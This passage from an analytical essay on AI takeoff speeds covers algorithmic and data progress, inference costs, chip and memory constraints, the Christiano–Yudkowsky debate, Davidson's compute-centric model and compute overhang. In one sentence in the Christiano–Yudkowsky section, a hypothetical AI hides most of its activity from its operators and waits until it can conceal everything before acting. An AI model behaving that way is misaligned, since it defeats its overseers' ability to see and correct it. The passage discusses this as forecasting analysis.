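| MIRI, weighted mean | 60-fold | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | $11 million |

Ho's table gives the Whitfill estimate as threefold and describes it as mostly about pretraining, so the summaries of these studies disagree. The fastest rates also make poor long-range forecasts. If 60-fold progress lasted for three years, the billion-dollar capability would cost about 1,400 dollars. A rate measured over two years in which developers learned to train reasoning models probably includes some one-time gains.

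### Why larger developers gain more from the same methods

Ho finds even his own estimate hard to reconcile with the designs of actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. A tenfold gain each year would compound to nearly a million-fold over that time, yet the two designs have a lot in common.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same error. Most components they tested saved less than half the compute.

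The savings also overlapped. Moving from an LSTM, the leading language model design before 2017, to a modern Transformer, the design that replaced it, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains together would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data and untested components, the total reduction was under 100-fold. The 2024 estimate for roughly the same history was 22,000-fold.

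Experiments with training runs of different sizes revealed most of the missing gain. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which took larger runs. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale because its error fell faster as compute increased.

A little algebra shows how large this effect can become. Suppose the removable part of the error is $aC^{-\alpha}$ under an old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ under a new one, where $C$ is now training compute and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Let $f(C)$ be the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed to match an old-method run of size $C$. Setting the two errors equal gives

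$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

With made-up exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, $f(C)$ grows with the cube root of compute, so a method that cuts the compute needed for a small run by a factor of two would cut it by a factor of 20 for a run 1,000 times larger. If the exponents are equal, the method saves the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly this constant saving for the changes made to Transformers since 2017.

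They then extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, about the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers increased efficiency 352-fold, and moving from an earlier rule for dividing compute to Chinchilla scaling increased it 3.7-fold. Everything else they counted added a further 2.6-fold. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be as little as 20-fold, less than the hardware gain from a decade of Moore's law.

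Large developers therefore get more out of the same published methods. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the gains as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With chips also improving 1.49-fold a year, the cost of a capability that takes a small training run would fall about 11-fold in three years, and the cost of one that takes a frontier-sized run would fall about 52-fold. Small developers may also fail to spot the best ideas, since a method that helps only in large runs can show little benefit in a small test. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have the same problem.

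Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the yearly rate also varies with the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, even without any new invention, but doesn't grow at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest LSTM runs used under $10^{17}$ FLOP and the 2023 figures extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The two big changes still explain most of the measured gain if the difference between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. But researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers, and similar effort might have made LSTMs scale better too. Ho finds the result persuasive as a partial explanation, but he points out that capabilities kept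 improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain.

### How much of the progress is better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that growth in compute doesn't explain. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter heavily, choose the mixture carefully, and add synthetic data generated by other models. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Ho, which suggests how much effort this takes. Millidge allows that true algorithmic advances have recently begun to contribute more, including new attention mechanisms and a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

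Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, supports him, at least at small scale. They took a publicly documented model recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

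Upgrading data and recipes together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two gains overlap, much as those from the components did in the ablations.

The split may be different at the frontier, because large models need a great deal of data and can absorb lower-quality text, while small models have little capacity to waste on it. Patel and Han also think compute savings understate what model research has achieved, since much of that research made very large training runs possible. Without methods that keep training stable across thousands of chips, a developer with ten times the compute might be unable to use it.

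If better data explains most of the fall in cost, the costs of developers trying to catch up depend on whether they can get that data. Anyone can copy a new optimiser from a one-page description in a research paper, but a developer that has paid experts to write training examples can keep those examples to itself.

### The cost of using a model

A capability that has become cheap to train can still be expensive to use. Developers can reduce the cost of each answer by training a smaller model on far more data than Chinchilla scaling recommends, but this makes training more expensive.

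Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of use by working out what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, for prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a low price per token and still run up a large bill. They then estimated

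$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t,$$

where the logit is a transformation that stretches out scores near 0 and 100 per cent, and $\beta_2$ is the trend in price at a fixed score. Their main results cover only models that improved on earlier ones in either price or score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
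|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for software includes values below one, so those data are consistent with no fall. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

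Part of any fall in price may come from thinner profit margins. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and serve, so competition keeps prices near cost. The price of using these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, they estimate algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. That result depends on which models they include. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone should have produced. They attribute this to many developers aiming for other things, such as speed.

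*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists this result beside the threefold estimate for training and a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the price study measures savings in running models, while the training estimate measures savings in training them.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model available on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even while inference gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but a record score takes 100 times as much of it, setting the record costs ten times more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, progress on the science questions among the main group of models was about half as fast. Holding cost constant made less difference on mathematics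 and software.

Longer reasoning raises the cost of training as well as inference. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The longer it reasons on each attempt, the more inference compute training uses.

### What could slow the fall

Scarce memory is the most immediate threat to cheaper computation. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that contract prices for ordinary memory rose about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Memory now makes up roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, and little new factory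 capacity will arrive before 2027 or 2028.

Matsuoka presents scenarios rather than forecasts. In his base scenario, the hardware cost of each operation falls by 25 per cent a year. If the shortage lasts until 2030, it falls by only 10 per cent a year. If frontier training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a frontier run that costs 1.5 billion dollars in 2026 would cost 18 billion by 2030 in the base scenario and 38 billion in the shortage scenario.

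The effect on the cost of a fixed capability is smaller, because most of the fall in that cost comes from better algorithms. The table compares Matsuoka's scenarios with a hypothetical slowdown in algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, close to the rate found in the small-scale experiments.

| Assumption | Chips, per year | Algorithms, per year | Cost of the $1 billion capability after three years |
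|---|---|---|---|
| Rates in the first example | 1.49-fold | 3-fold | $11 million |
| Matsuoka's base scenario | 1.33-fold | 3-fold | $16 million |
| Matsuoka's shortage scenario | 1.11-fold | 3-fold | $27 million |
| Slower algorithms only | 1.49-fold | 1.5-fold | $90 million |
| Shortage and slower algorithms | 1.11-fold | 1.5-fold | $216 million |

The last case is plausible if algorithmic progress itself depends on growing compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute produces better algorithms, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, they estimate that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The delay depends on the assumed link between compute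 and algorithms, for which they have only limited experimental evidence. Compute has grown and algorithms have improved steadily since 2019, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how either would progress without the other.

Data could run short as well. Most of the data sets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so many times before the gains shrink. Synthetic data might extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post about Millidge's essay, predicts that developers will run out of data between 2028 and 2031, around the time they will also have to wait for new chip factories.

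## Why expensive training tends to make progress gradual

Without better algorithms, a developer that wants a much better model must buy much more compute. Few developers can multiply their spending quickly, so few can produce a sudden gain this way. The strength of this argument depends on how much the extra spending improves the model.

Cunningham and colleagues take a slope from Epoch AI's work: about 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold increase in training compute, which means multiplying it by $e$, or about 2.718. If compute rises from $C_0$ to $C_1$ and the algorithms stay the same, then

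$$\text{ECI gain} = 6.5 \times \ln\left(\frac{C_1}{C_0}\right).$$

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15. With the algorithms of 2024, a developer would have needed about 22 times the compute to gain those 20 points.

### The price of a jump

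Suppose a developer has just spent $1 billion on a training run, and its algorithms and the price of compute stay the same. The table shows how many points a larger run would add, and how long the frontier would take to gain as many at its pace since late 2024, which is 14 points a year according to Epoch AI.

| Cost of the new run | ECI gain | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4.5 points | 4 months |
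| $10 billion | 15 points | 13 months |
| $100 billion | 30 points | 26 months |

A developer could therefore make a sudden gain through spending alone, but it would have to increase its spending nearly tenfold in one step to get a year's progress. Two years' progress would take about 74 billion dollars, almost four times what Anthropic spent on all its compute in the first nine months of 2026. Enough chips might not be available, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. A very large data centre also takes about two years to build. Investors will usually want to see what a 3-billion-dollar model can do before they pay for a 10-billion-dollar one, and the larger model then adds only about 8 points.

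Each additional billion dollars adds less than the one before, with the second adding 4.5 points and the tenth adding 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues describe the relationship between compute and capability as close to log-linear across many orders of magnitude, so there is no sign of a spending level at which returns suddenly improve. Ho and colleagues built the index without assuming how capability changes with compute, so the log-linear pattern is not simply a result of how they calculated the scores.

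Growing budgets account for much of the current pace of progress. Under the formula, training budgets that grow 3.5-fold a year add 8.1 points a year, chips that improve 1.49-fold add 2.6, and algorithms that improve threefold add 7.1. If budgets stopped growing and nothing else changed, the yearly gain would drop from about 18 points to just under 10.

But the measured gain is 14 points, so at least one of these figures is too high. The slope is a likely candidate, because it comes from comparing different models rather than from training one design at many sizes. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gains attributed to compute may have come from the methods. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that recent models outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of compute. His trends also leave out many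 of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute those models took.

Older data raise the same doubt. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that scores rose about 8 points a year before April 2024. Training compute was growing fivefold a year. At 6.5 points per e-fold (a roughly 2.7-fold increase), that growth should have added more than 10 points a year even without better algorithms. But Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

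If the true slope is half as steep, a tenfold increase in spending would buy only 7.5 points, making a sudden jump through spending even less affordable. But fivefold growth in compute would then account for only about 5 of the 14 points gained each year, leaving 9 for better methods, compared with 3.5 at the original slope. The budget argument would therefore be stronger for gains from compute but would apply to a smaller share of progress, because better methods can be cheap to develop.

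### Would anyone leave a cheap breakthrough lying around?

Christiano's argument for gradual progress applies to cheap ideas as well as expensive compute. He argued that someone will probably build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first, and that this version would still be very valuable. *Takeoff speeds* argues that an AI just short of incredible intelligence would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. Its owners would profit from it, and they or their rivals would pay for the next improvement, leaving less for any final breakthrough to add.

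Investors help keep progress gradual. At the slope above, a developer with a $1 billion model would have to spend another $9 billion to gain 15 points. Funding researchers to find an equally valuable method for $100 million would be far cheaper, and many companies are looking for such opportunities, so someone should already have paid for any large gain that is both cheap and foreseeable. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one-third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

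Yudkowsky answered him in September 2021, in an online discussion that *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* reviews. He accepted that a weaker version nearly always comes first but denied that it has to be useful, because a system can share 95 per cent of its successor's technology and have far less than 95 per cent of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not slightly slower powered aeroplanes. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods.

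He also thought investors miss many good ideas in their early forms. If they reliably funded such ideas, there should have been a company with most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and a cryptocurrency with a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. He could not think of a clear case like this. With AI, a slightly worse system's results might not persuade a board to spend 100 million dollars on scaling up.

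Some of his thresholds lie outside the technology. For example, an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Its behaviour could then change abruptly even if its skill at concealment had improved smoothly.

Both men also drew on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and that features nobody is optimising often change quickly. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he expected it to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought the example still proved that a small change in design can produce a wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. That is hard to deny, but it leaves open how likely AI developers are to come across such a change before they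 have built many useful systems without it.

A simple calculation suggests that even when an AI becomes useful only after its error rate falls below a threshold, the expense of training can make the change gradual. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes 0.6 per cent of jobs. At 99 per cent accuracy it finishes 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. A customer would see the AI go from worthless to useful as its error rate fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. But if halving the error rate takes ten times the effective compute (an invented figure), that improvement takes about 200 times as much. Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps threefold, so effective compute grows perhaps 15-fold a year and the change would take about two years. For it to happen in a week,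 someone would have to find a new method that made training about 200 times more efficient.

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is the best recent test of the claim about investors. Epoch AI found that the frontier's pace nearly doubled after April of that year, from about 8 to about 15 ECI points a year, as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's time horizon also began to grow about 40 per cent faster that October. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the ECI frontier has risen roughly in a straight line. Progress sped up without a jump, which looks like what Christiano would expect. But reinforcement learning was decades old by then, so developers may have overlooked a good investment for years, as Yudkowsky would expect. Or the technique may have worked well only once the underlying models were good enough.

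A second test, comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4, fits Christiano's view less well. GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, a saving worth about 10 points, or nine months of progress, at 6.5 points per e-fold. Capabilities did not jump, because OpenAI reached roughly the existing frontier for less money. If it had used the same methods in a run as large as Grok 4's, it might have moved the frontier by most of a year in one release. Competition had evidently not equalised the efficiency of the leading developers, although the gap in compute may reflect xAI's spending more than any breakthrough at OpenAI.

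Rising costs have strengthened Christiano's case for gradual progress since 2021. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a laboratory gets an exciting result from an AI that improves other AIs, then gives it ten times as many chips. When a large run cost tens of millions of dollars, a laboratory could do that fairly quietly. A tenfold increase on a frontier run now costs billions, and the developer would probably have to explain the spending to investors and cloud providers. It would not face this obstacle if the AI's discovery needed little extra compute.

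### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

In a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson turned this into a calculation. He simulated how quickly the effective compute of the largest training run would grow across the gap between AI that could readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them:

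$$\text{time to cross the gap} \approx \frac{\text{size of the gap}}{\text{average growth rate}},$$

with both measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

His best guess for the gap was 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gave a smaller estimate. In people, a 10 per cent larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, which by what he called heroic extrapolation gives about 120 points for a brain ten times larger. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. This comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, but an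 AI with unusual strengths could automate a fifth of tasks long before it could do the rest, which would widen the gap.

Davidson first estimated how fast AI could progress on human investment alone. He expected that once companies "wake up" to AI's economic potential, the largest training run would use a rapidly growing share of the world's chips. Effective compute would grow about fivefold a year until that share reached a limit, then about 2.5-fold a year. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take about eight years, or 12 once he included more bottlenecks.

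The next step was to let AI do some of the work. If AI automates a share $x$ of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and total research output rises by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{1-x}.$$

Cheap AI labour can raise output further, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. A best-guess estimate of that limit puts the largest possible factor at $1/(1-x)^3$, where $x$ is the share of tasks automated. Automating half of the tasks would therefore raise output between twofold and eightfold. These gains speed up the improvement of algorithms and chips, while AI's contribution to the economy helps pay for larger training runs. Including these effects cuts the estimated time to cross the gap from 12 years to about five.

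Finally, he ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The typical gap was smaller, about 2,000-fold, because the gap below human-level AI can't be large if human-level AI is easy to train. That cut the median to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy cut it to about three. One run in ten took less than 0.8 years and one in ten took more than 12.5.

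The result depends most on the size of the gap and the related question of how much compute human-level AI needs. Human investment alone would cross a 100-fold gap in two to three years. Davidson's median guess was that human-level AI would take $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. When he lowered this to $10^{31}$ in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his probability of a takeoff of less than a year rose from about 25 to about 40 per cent. If human-level AI needs less compute, it would arrive while the largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, so a developer could cross much of the gap by buying or renting more.

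Several of the inputs now look too low.

| Input | Davidson's assumption after "wake-up", per year | Recent estimates, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | Share of the world's chips grows about 3-fold until it reaches a limit; total chip spending grows 1.26-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | About 1.26-fold at first, then faster | 1.49-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.37-fold before any AI help | 3-fold to 10-fold |
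| Human research effort on algorithms | About 1.3-fold | 2-fold to 3-fold, counting all staff |

Spending has stayed closest to his assumption. His assumption for algorithmic efficiency was much too low, partly because he deliberately chose a cautious rate. The staff figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collected for the leading companies, include people who do no research, but that can't easily explain such a large difference.

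If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, developers will cross a 10,000-fold gap in about 3.4 years, even if AI speeds up research no more than it does now. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the time falls to about 2.4 years. But the largest run cannot take a growing share of the world's chips forever. If its compute grew only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms improved threefold, crossing the gap would take about 4.6 years. The ECI implies a similar time, since a 10,000-fold gap is worth about 60 points, which would take a little over four years at 14 points a year.

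All of these times are measured from when AI can readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed way to tell when that happens. Davidson expected companies to increase investment sharply once AI could readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, worth roughly 3 trillion dollars a year. Spending and hiring surged while AI revenue was still far below that figure. This early growth may bring human-level AI closer, but it also leaves less room for the rapid scaling that produced his fastest takeoffs.

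AI's contribution to research may also be larger than Davidson expected. He guessed that when AI could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues found that technical workers in a METR survey already report being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, and Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Both figures come from people's own estimates, and a programmer who works twice as fast does not necessarily make discoveries twice as fast.

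The framework cannot settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because Davidson assumed that capabilities rise continuously with compute and research effort. It also omits data as an input and the delay between training an AI and using it. Davidson adjusted for such omissions by judgement, which widened his range of estimates for the length of takeoff. He estimated a one-in-ten chance that it would take less than 0.3 years and a one-in-ten chance that it would take more than 20.

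### When to start a training run

Falling costs also affect how much each new model improves on the last. A developer with a fixed budget and a release date can start training now, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out the best compromise in *The longest training run*.

Let $g$ be the continuous yearly rate at which the effective compute per day of training grows with the start date. If a run starts at time $s$ and must end at time $T$, its total effective compute is proportional to

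$$e^{gs}(T-s).$$

Waiting another day improves every remaining day of the run by a factor that depends on $g$, but there is one day fewer. The gain and the loss balance when

$$T-s = \frac{1}{g}.$$

If the cost of a given capability falls 4.5-fold a year, $g$ is $\ln(4.5)$, or about 1.5, and the best run lasts about eight months. If budgets also grow 3.5-fold a year and the developer must buy all its chips at the start, $g$ is about 2.76 and the best run lasts a little over four months.

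| Run length, with costs falling 4.5-fold a year | Effective compute, compared with the best run |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 53% |
| 4 months | 83% |
| 8 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 91% |
| 24 months | 40% |

A developer loses little if its training run isn't exactly the optimal length. A four-month run produces a model that scores a bit more than one ECI point below what the optimal length would give, which is about a month of progress at the frontier's recent pace. With a two-year run, the gap is almost six points, and the model's algorithms would be two years old at release.

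The original estimates were longer because Sevilla and colleagues used slower rates of progress. They got 3.6 years when they counted only better chips, and 1.2 years when they also counted better algorithms. In a later update with faster rates, Epoch AI put the limit at 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The update left out growing budgets, reasoning that a developer could, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run instead of waiting for the money. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for this case, where the chips can change during the run but the algorithms stay fixed. With current rates for budgets, chips and algorithms, it gives about six months.

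Actual runs have mostly stayed within these limits, though not because developers follow the formula. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* examined 95 training runs, the longest of which took six months. On average, the developers used chips about two and a half years old, which cost roughly twice as much per operation as the best available. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said they don't plan their runs around future chips because new ones arrive in large, unpredictable steps. Waiting a few months often brings no better chip.

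Renting chips further shortens the best length for a training run. A developer that rents can wait until close to its deadline and then train briefly on a huge number of chips, up to the number that can usefully work on one model. Owners have a weaker form of this incentive, since their chips are still useful after the run. A commenter on *The longest training run* suggested that developers, who regularly save their runs, could instead resume them with better chips or even better learning methods. A model that its developer keeps upgrading has no natural end date, and the developer could release improved versions along the way.

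Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to reach the limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and developers did not add chips any faster, growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, slowing frontier progress by about two ECI points a year. Adding chips has already contributed more to compute growth than lengthening runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares the original Transformer, which took 12 hours on 8 chips, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took about two months on around 16,000. The number of chips grew 2,000-fold and the length of the run about 120-fold.

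The formula also gives a typical size for each step. If a developer trains one model after another, each for the best length of $1/g$, every run has $e$ times the effective compute of the previous one. At the slope above, each run adds 6.5 ECI points. If costs fall faster, the steps stay the same size but come more often, for example every four months instead of every eight. With five equally good developers releasing models at evenly spaced times, the frontier would move by about 1.3 points per release.

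These steps stay small only if methods improve steadily between runs. If researchers find a method that gives a tenfold improvement just before a run starts, the next model gets the whole gain at once. A developer that trains a model every four months can also use the method sooner than one halfway through a two-year run.

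## How the same costs can produce sudden gains

High training costs keep progress gradual as long as developers keep scaling up and better methods arrive steadily. Progress could still jump if a developer put millions of copies of a newly capable model to work at once, or scaled up quickly after holding back. It could also jump if researchers found a cheap method that made existing chips far more productive.

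### Train once, run many copies

A developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. Salamon (2011) gave this as one of four reasons to expect fast progress after the first human-level AI. Another was speed, because software runs faster on faster hardware, while brains run at a fixed rate.

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, but a running copy needs only a few dozen. Suppose a model takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train, about as much as Grok 4, and $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token to run. With as much compute as training took, the developer could then process

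$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 2.5 \times 10^{15} \text{ tokens}.$$

A worker who gets through 10 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year processes 72 million tokens, so this is about 35 million worker-years. If training took six months, the same chips could do the work of 70 million people for the next six months.

The estimate is high because a model that takes so little compute to run would have to train on about 830 trillion tokens to use up $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. If the developer instead trained a larger model on 100 trillion tokens, each token would take about $1.7 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP to process. The chips would then supply about 4 million worker-years, which is still far more people than any AI company employs.

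Extra chips are worth even more to a developer that uses some of them to train a better model. Epoch AI derives this from two assumptions. Let $T$ be training compute and $I$ inference compute. Doubling $I$ runs twice as many copies and doubles output. Developers can also trade one kind of compute for the other. They can train a small model for longer so that each answer costs less, or let a weaker model make many attempts and pick the best. If ten times the training compute saves a factor of $10^c$ in inference compute, then

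$$\text{output} \propto I \times T^{c}.$$

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that $c$ is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples a developer's output, because it can run twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. The trade works only across a few orders of magnitude, and no model can produce an original token for less than about one operation, so these returns must eventually run out.

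Increasing returns can make growth very fast without making it discontinuous. Epoch AI illustrates this with a toy economy in which AIs make chips and reinvest everything they produce. Each doubling of the chip stock multiplies its growth rate by $2^c$, yet output follows a smooth curve. The millions of copies can cause a jump only if the new model can do something valuable that its predecessor could not.

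The previous model is usually already running on the same chips, so the developer gains only the difference between the two models, not a whole new workforce. If each run has 2.7 times the effective compute of the last and $c$ is 1, the same inference chips become about 2.7 times as productive with each release. That gain is large, but it is part of the trend because every release brings it. The case for a jump therefore depends on whether the slightly worse version is useful, which Christiano and Yudkowsky dispute. If the old model finishes half of the jobs and the new one finishes 60 per cent, output rises by a fifth, but if the old model finishes none, all of the new model's output is a gain.

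Reasoning models also use far more tokens than the example includes. At 10 tokens a second, an hour of a person's work is equivalent to 36,000 tokens. If a model needs a million tokens of reasoning for the same work (an invented figure), the 35 million worker-years fall to about 1.25 million.

The first model able to do a task may even cost more than a person. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in one version of the test, at a cost of 18,817 dollars, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the rates ARC Prize paid its human testers, that money would have bought more than 1,000 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test set. If an AI costs 20 times as much as a person and its price falls fivefold a year, it will match the person's price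 in just under two years. In that case, employers would adopt it gradually, unless the work was valuable or urgent enough to justify the early price.

A million extra researchers also don't make research a million times faster, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten. Faster copies would help until the time needed for experiments limited the pace.

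### Compute overhang

A developer can also create a jump by waiting. Suppose it keeps its budget flat and trains nothing for two years, while the cost of a given capability falls 4.5-fold a year. Its next run will have $4.5^2$, or about 20 times, the effective compute of its last. At 6.5 ECI points per e-fold, that adds about 20 points in a single release, equal to 17 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

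However, this developer would only be catching up. A rival with the same budget that trained a new model every few months would have reached the same level in small steps, and the frontier would have risen 28 points at its recent pace. Even if the developer saved three annual budgets and spent them on one run, it would gain about 27 points. The jump would matter much more if every developer had waited, because nobody would have seen or used the models in between.

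*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues against a moratorium on large training runs on the grounds that it would directly increase the overhang. A sudden improvement in chips or increase in the money available for them could have the same effect.

OpenAI has used the idea to argue for developing AI early. Its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI generally smarter than humans, would give people and institutions time to adapt. Of the four combinations of short or long timelines to AGI and slow or fast takeoff, many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were safest. The essay said short timelines also made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". If AGI arrives while chips are scarce and expensive, its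 developer cannot quickly train something much larger.

A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in talks to raise up to 7 trillion dollars for chip production. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* objected that hugely increasing the supply of chips would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about. Even 1 per cent of the 7 trillion dollars would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Obsolete doubted that he would raise the full amount, but thought the attempt was hard to reconcile with his essay.

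If developers use each new chip as soon as it leaves the factory, capabilities rise as the chips arrive and little unused capacity builds up, so more chips do not necessarily mean a larger overhang. But a developer can reassign chips that are already in use within days, and a larger stock would make any sudden discovery more powerful even if no chip had ever been idle. Altman's essay was about how much a developer could scale up after reaching AGI, and on that question Obsolete's criticism seems right.

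A different weakness in OpenAI's argument is that costs fall partly because developers keep doing large runs. Developers learn from these runs which methods work at scale, and demand from AI companies helps pay for better chips. If everyone stopped doing large runs, the overhang would grow more slowly. The table shows how much effective compute and capability a developer with a flat budget would gain after two years without training.

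| What improves during the two years | Effective compute of the next run | ECI gain | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
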